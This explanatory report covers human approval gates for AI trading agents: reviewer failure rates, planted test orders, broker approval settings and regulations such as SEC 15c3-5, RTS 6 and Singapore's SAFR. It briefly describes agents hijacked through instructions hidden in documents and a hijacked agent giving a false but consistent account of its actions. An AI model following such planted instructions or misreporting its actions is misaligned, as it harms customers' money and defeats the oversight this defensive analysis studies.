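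A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. No money left Citigroup. In *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), the bank said that a payment of this size could not have gone out and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving.

A default-reject timeout wouldn't have stopped either error, because the approvers answered. The cases show that people who rely on the same screen or belief can make the same mistake. We can't tell from them how often second approvers fail, because the mistaken payments they catch are rarely reported.

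A second approver helps less when both approvers tend to miss the same requests. Suppose half of all bad requests are obvious and half are subtle, and each approver catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. One approver catches 50% overall. If two approvers' misses were unrelated, together they would catch 75%, a gain of 25 points. But both tend to miss the subtle requests, so together they catch 99% of the obvious ones and 19% of the subtle ones, or 59% overall, a gain of nine points.

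The second approver is more useful if she works from different information. For the $280 payment, she could have typed the amount from the original instruction into a blank field, and the software could have compared the two figures. If she had used the same backup screen, she might have missed the 15 zeros too. Retyping the amount wouldn't have helped with Revlon, because the staff knew the right figure but misunderstood the software. They needed a line like the ones on the request card, such as "$900 million will leave the bank".

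Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve. A colleague whose bonus depends on the same trade would be a poor second approver. Some mistakes can be prevented without relying on a reviewer's attention. For example, a hard block at $1 billion on the backup screen would have stopped the $81 trillion credit.

### How to measure whether the review is real

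A firm can look for signs of careless review in its approval log. Besides the decision times, edits and rejections that Hsu and colleagues look for, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation:

| Measure | Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Complex orders take no longer than simple ones | The card makes both easy to judge |
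| Rejections | The rate falls from month to month | The agent has improved |
| Edits | The reviewer never changes an order | The orders need no changes |
| Requests for detail | The reviewer stops opening the records behind large orders | The card already contains what she needs |

A firm can get more direct evidence by putting a test order with a known error in the approval queue, such as an extra zero or a missing protective option, and recording whether the reviewer catches it. Hsu and colleagues include such tests in their draft and require the software to stop the test order even if the reviewer approves it. In a trading system, the final check before the broker should refuse every test order, and neither the agent nor the reviewer should be able to tell which orders are tests.

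Other industries already test reviewers with planted cases. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues describe how US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to them, or face sanctions. Pistillo and colleagues recommend counting how many planted errors get past both the automated checks and the human reviewers, which would show whether the reviewers catch errors that the software misses.

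Expired tests need a separate count because a timeout rejects a bad order whether or not a reviewer noticed the problem. Suppose a firm plants one bad order a week. Over a year, 12 of the 52 expire, and the reviewers catch 24 of the 40 they answer, a catch rate of 60%. If the firm counted the expired orders as caught, the rate would appear to be 69%, and it would rise further if the reviewers were away more often.

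Forty answered tests are still too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. If three people shared the work, each would have answered about 13 tests, too few to tell a good reviewer from a lucky one.

The result may also overstate how well reviewers perform, since Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Frequent tests also make bad orders more common in the queue. If one real request in 100 is bad and the firm adds one bad test order for every 20 real requests, nearly 6% of the queue is bad. Since people are better at finding common problems than rare ones, this may help reviewers catch real errors too, but the benefit could disappear when the tests stop. Telling reviewers the answer after each test would also give them quick feedback.

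Nobody yet knows what score on these measures is good enough. Hsu and colleagues warn in their September 2026 draft that the link between the measures and an agent's autonomy rating still needs validation in the field. They leave open which patterns in an approval log reveal careful review, and whether tests for complacency predict how people handle unusual cases in real operations. They also say that outside assessors can't assess human control without the approval log from the actual deployment, however good their test environment is.

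Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using the measures to punish staff. Mitchell and colleagues describe this kind of monitoring as workplace surveillance that a firm could reuse for performance reviews. They suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training.

Punishment could also make the measurements unreliable. A reviewer who must meet a minimum decision time can leave the card open while she does something else, and one who fears missing a test can reject anything unfamiliar. Rejecting unfamiliar requests would raise her catch rate but also block good trades, so the firm should always report the catch rate alongside the share of good requests she approves.

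## What do brokers offer and regulators require?

Whether retail investors have to approve their agents' orders depends mainly on their broker. Inskip's *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (2026) compares the seven US brokers she reviews that run an official connection for AI agents. All seven launched these connections in 2026 and changed what they offer between 31 July and 2 November, when she last checked.

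| Broker | Does a person approve each order? | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Yes | It can only write drafts |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | No | It trades only with cash in a separate partition |
| TradeStation | Yes | The account's existing permissions and risk controls |
| Webull | Yes through Webull's own server, no through software on the customer's computer | The customer can cap order sizes and choose the permitted stocks |
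| Robinhood | By default for agents built in its app, but not for outside agents | It trades only in a separate account |
| Moomoo | Only if the customer chooses | None listed, and it trades in the main account |
| Public | No, though the customer approves each automated strategy once | None that the customer can set |
| tastytrade | No | $50,000 of buying power per order by default |

Inskip reports an expiry time for unapproved orders at only one broker, Interactive Brokers, where it is seven days. A customer of one of the other brokers could find out what happens there by submitting a tiny order and not approving it.

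### Interactive Brokers before and after October

*Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that customers had to approve every order when Interactive Brokers opened its accounts to Anthropic's Claude in June 2026. That is still the standard arrangement. The agent's draft appears in a separate tab, where the customer either rejects it or opens it as an order they can edit and submit. Interactive Brokers promises in *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* that drafts never become orders automatically, so doing nothing results in no trade.

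Seven days is a long window for some trades. Inskip asked Claude for an options trade that would profit if USO, an oil fund, rose 9.7% within two weeks. Option prices implied an annual volatility of about 59%, which by the square-root rule means a typical move of about 8% over five trading days. By the time the draft expired, the fund could have risen most of that 9.7% or fallen just as far. The draft's limit price would keep the customer from overpaying, but it wouldn't show whether the trade still made sense.

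Inskip, who has worked in the brokerage industry for 15 years, also found a mistake in Claude's reasoning that many customers would have missed. Claude preferred options that expired on 21 August to ones that expired on 14 August, partly because they offered an extra week at the same cost. But the trade involved buying one option and selling another, and the extra week would also preserve the value of the option sold. If the fund reached $140 on 13 August, the later pair would be worth about $6.30 a share and the earlier pair about $8.30, a difference of $200 on a contract covering 100 shares.

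On 21 October, Interactive Brokers introduced an optional mode in which the agent submits orders without approval. The agent can use only cash that the customer has moved into an "AI Partition", a separate part of the account. It can trade eligible stocks and stock options, but it can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* describes the mode as planned for eligible clients of its US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies. The mode is closed to new sign-ups from clients of its British company.

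To qualify, a customer must approve and execute at least ten of the agent's trades over two weeks. Each must be worth $100 or more, according to Inskip. This gives her some experience of the agent, but it's a weak test of both the customer and the agent. If 1% of the agent's drafts are bad, there is a 90% chance that ten drafts contain no bad ones. Rejected drafts don't count toward the ten, so a customer in a hurry to qualify has a reason to approve them. Interactive Brokers plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative.

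The autonomous mode also protects only partly against falling prices. An agent can sell without waiting for approval, so a stop-loss request can't expire unread. But its orders last only until the end of the day. If the agent goes offline overnight, the stop-loss is gone the next morning. The customer can't move existing shares into the partition, so the agent can protect only the shares it bought there.

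Withdrawing the agent's access doesn't cancel pending or partly filled orders, so a customer who disconnects the agent in an emergency has to cancel them herself.

### Who controls the approval step

At Robinhood, whether approvals are on by default depends on where the agent runs. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises them as on by default, which is true of agents that customers build inside its app. Inskip reports that approvals are off by default for outside agents and that Robinhood is still rolling out the setting. With approvals on, the agent proposes a trade and the customer places it in the app.

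According to Inskip, certain trades may still need the customer's approval when the setting is off. For other trades, any pause for approval depends on the agent. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists separate tools for simulating and placing an order, so an agent could place an order without showing the customer a preview.

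Webull has a similar split. Since 29 September, orders prepared through its own server have waited for the customer to confirm them in Webull. Webull's documentation describes separate tools for previewing and placing orders in the version that customers run on their own computers. Inskip notes that Webull recommends the preview but doesn't enforce it. The server tools that Webull lists for Singapore can't place orders at all.

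Some AI apps have their own approval settings. For example, Claude's desktop app lets users always allow an action at Interactive Brokers, require permission each time, or block it. A customer who connects a different app loses this setting, but an approval step at the broker covers every app that uses the connection.

Even a strict check on new orders can leave cancellations unchecked. At tastytrade, an agent must complete a trial run before it places an order, but it can cancel an order immediately. Cancelling a stop-loss exposes the account to a larger loss, even without a new trade. A gate should treat cancelling a protective order as risky but let the agent freely cancel an unfilled purchase.

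Public asks customers to approve a strategy rather than each trade. The customer describes the strategy in ordinary language and confirms it once, and the agent then trades without alerting her first. She may scrutinize a strategy more closely than a single order, but Public doesn't let her cap the agent's spending.

### How a separate balance limits losses

A separate account limits losses even if no one reviews the trades. Suppose a customer has $200,000 in savings and moves $5,000 of it into an account for her agent. If someone hijacks the agent and it puts everything into a worthless stock, she loses $5,000. That limit holds whether she was asleep or would have approved the purchase without reading it, while a default-reject timeout would help only if she was asleep.

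If one bad order could lose the full $200,000, an approval gate would match this only if the reviewer caught 97.5% of such orders, bringing the average loss down to $5,000. The radiologists in the earlier study caught 70% of the added cancers at work. The customer would still lose all $200,000 whenever the reviewer missed a bad order.

The limit holds only if the agent can't borrow, sell short or draw on the customer's other money. Interactive Brokers' partition excludes borrowing and short selling. The customer can also undo the limit by adding money. If she replaces a lost $5,000 every month, she could lose $60,000 in a year, so it helps if she decides in advance how much she is willing to add.

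Robinhood's agents can trade in only one account, but they can read the balances, positions and order history of every Robinhood account the customer has. Someone who hijacks the agent could learn a great deal about the customer's finances without making a trade.

Caps on single orders are a weaker safeguard than a separate balance. The Webull software that customers run on their own computers comes with limits of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order. The 2,000-share purchase from the running example would exceed both limits, but the agent could split it into smaller orders unless another limit applied to the total.

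### Approving an agent's card purchases

Robinhood also issues a virtual credit card for agents, the *Agentic Credit Card*. The customer can approve each purchase in the app or let the agent buy things within a monthly limit. The limit is compulsory if she turns approvals off.

That is a sensible rule, because either a person or a budget always restricts the agent's spending. The two controls prevent different problems. A $300 monthly limit caps the damage but lets the agent spend $300 on things the customer doesn't want. Approval lets her refuse each of those purchases, but the bill can keep growing if she approves carelessly. Using both takes little extra effort, since the monthly limit needs no attention once she has set it.

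The help page doesn't state how long a purchase waits for approval. For shopping, a short window is often enough, because a price or a restaurant table may be gone within minutes. Fortune (2026) describes another option, an alert when the agent spends more than a chosen amount, though an alert alone doesn't hold the purchase. Fortune also reports that the payment companies Stripe and Ramp offer virtual cards for agents.

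Robinhood's terms make the customer solely responsible for purchases an agent makes on her instructions. US law generally caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but the terms treat the agent as authorised. It's less clear who should pay if an attacker hijacks the agent and buys something the customer never requested.

### What trading rules require

The main US and European rules on automated trading require software limits and human supervision. Neither requires a person to approve each order.

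In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight Capital broke, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, or that give customers access to one. A broker must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and reject orders that look wrong in price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so it can't rely on a limit inside the customer's agent. It must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

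The European equivalent is known as RTS 6, and its British version appeared earlier in the discussion of hard blocks and kill switches. It applies to investment firms that trade with algorithms and to those that give clients direct electronic access to markets. This table separates the automatic controls from the duties that fall to people:

| Rule | Automatic limits before a trade | Stopping trading | What a person has to approve |
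|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Credit or capital, price, size, duplicates | The rule doesn't name a kill switch | The controls as a whole, each year |
| RTS 6 | Price, order value, order volume, number of messages | The firm must be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | New algorithms, major updates and exceptions to blocked orders |

RTS 6 therefore contains a human approval gate, but it applies before a release, like the one that could have helped Knight. Someone designated by senior management must authorise a new trading algorithm or a substantial update before the firm uses it. This rule is hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the agent's behaviour can change with its instructions or the news it reads, and the firm would have to decide which of those changes count as substantial.

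The European rules define algorithmic trading broadly enough to include systems that make decisions at any stage of creating, routing or executing an order, so adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically take a firm outside them.

The software limits in both rules protect the market and the broker as much as the customer, so a limit that suits an exchange may be far too high for one person's savings.

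### Do any rules require human approval?

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, comes closer to recommending human approval. It lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk, and suggests that brokers consider where to keep a person in the loop. But the report creates no new legal duties and mainly covers agents that brokers use in their own business, not those that customers connect.

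Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets human oversight requirements for "high-risk" systems, but it probably doesn't apply to an ordinary trading agent because trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, so Article 14 could apply to an agent that approves loans.

Where it does apply, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each action. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

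Other parts of US law were written for human decision-makers. In an analysis on LexBlog, lawyers at Husch Blackwell give the example of spoofing, which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it executes. If an agent does this by its own logic, it's unclear whose intent counts. Human approval could sometimes make this easier to answer, since a person who knowingly approved a pattern of such orders would have the intent. But a customer who approves one order at a time might never see the pattern.

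The lawyers also ask whether an agent that recommends trades is giving investment advice under US law. If it is, the law could treat the agent's developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it to customers as the adviser. The lawyers expect regulators to settle this case by case, possibly over many years.

### Singapore's four outcomes

In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a framework that addresses agents directly. It developed the framework with banks and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Firms can adapt it as an industry reference, but Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it isn't regulatory guidance, doesn't set out what supervisors expect and doesn't predict future rules.

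The checkpoint first confirms the agent's identity and then compares the proposed action with the firm's rules. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* lists four possible outcomes. The examples in this table show how a firm might apply them to the investment account:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A $500 purchase of a fund the customer has already approved |
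| Deny | The software blocks it | An order above the $150,000 limit |
| Escalate | A person decides | The $100,000 stock purchase |
| Observe | The action goes ahead with a flag | A small purchase at an unusual hour |

Only "escalate" is an approval gate. Under "observe", the trade happens before anyone looks at the flag, so it suits actions that are easy to reverse. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026), a software company's commentary on the framework, lists reversibility as one of five factors that affect the outcome, along with the amount of money, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity and how unusual the action is.

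Having four outcomes saves the reviewer's attention for decisions that need it. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* explains that agents can work at a speed and scale that make manual intervention impractical. JPMorganChase's response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, similarly lists escalation for higher-risk actions among the bank's practices, along with automatic circuit breakers and ways for people to override an agent.

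An escalated request still needs a deadline. According to Boksic, SAFR describes today's escalations as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" and criticizes them for lacking a deadline or audit record. But neither Boksic nor the law firms' summaries give a time limit or a default for requests that nobody answers. A firm adopting the framework should choose both, since leaving an order on hold indefinitely would bring back the problem of stale requests.

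A firm could check its reviewers by measuring their decision times from SAFR's audit log, which records how long each stage takes, the rules applied and the outcome. The information shown to the reviewer may be less reliable. Part of the record comes from the agent's own account of its actions, and SAFR acknowledges that an attacker could make a hijacked agent produce a false but consistent account. This is another reason to fill the approval screen from the firm's own records.

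A checkpoint inside a firm is also hard for outsiders to assess. Hsu and colleagues point out that outsiders can't inspect the checkpoint's limits unless the firm also states what its agents are allowed to do.

### Does compulsory approval protect customers or brokers?

The best reason to require approval is that it prevents the agent from placing orders on its own. An agent that misreads an instruction, or follows one hidden in a document, can only draft a bad order. If the customer is away, the order isn't placed. Inskip ranks Interactive Brokers first partly for this reason, and her discovery of Claude's mistake is an example of what a knowledgeable reviewer can catch.

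Critics can reply that compulsory approval gives the customer a task she may be unable to do well, and that she will then be blamed for a bad trade because the log records her approval. The Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An investor has more at stake, but she may know less about options than those testers knew about code.

Broker contracts, though, already place most of the responsibility on customers. Interactive Brokers holds clients responsible for all orders submitted by their accounts. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for their agents' trades, whether or not approvals are on. Inskip reports that tastytrade, which has no human approval step, makes customers responsible for unattended trading. Removing the approval step wouldn't shift trading losses to the broker.

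Approval may still matter in a dispute. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised that its support staff could compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. A customer who asked for 200 shares and got 2,000 has a reasonable complaint. Her complaint is weaker if she approved a screen that displayed 2,000, even if it was her fortieth approval of the day.

Large firms are in a different position. Regulators fined Citigroup's London subsidiary even though its trader had clicked "OK", because the firm was responsible for the controls around that trader. A retail broker likewise chooses the approval screen, the defaults and the available limits. It could reasonably bear the loss when the screen misstated an order or the software failed to enforce a limit, while the customer bore the loss on any trade that was shown accurately and that she chose to make. Unlike a blanket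 disclaimer, that division would reward brokers for building clear screens and enforcing limits.

The objection to compulsory approval is therefore strongest when a broker offers approval instead of caps. TradeStation requires approval for every order but publishes no caps of its own for agents. Webull lets customers set caps, and its own server also waits for approval. A customer who taps "approve" without reading can lose less at Webull if she has set the caps low enough.
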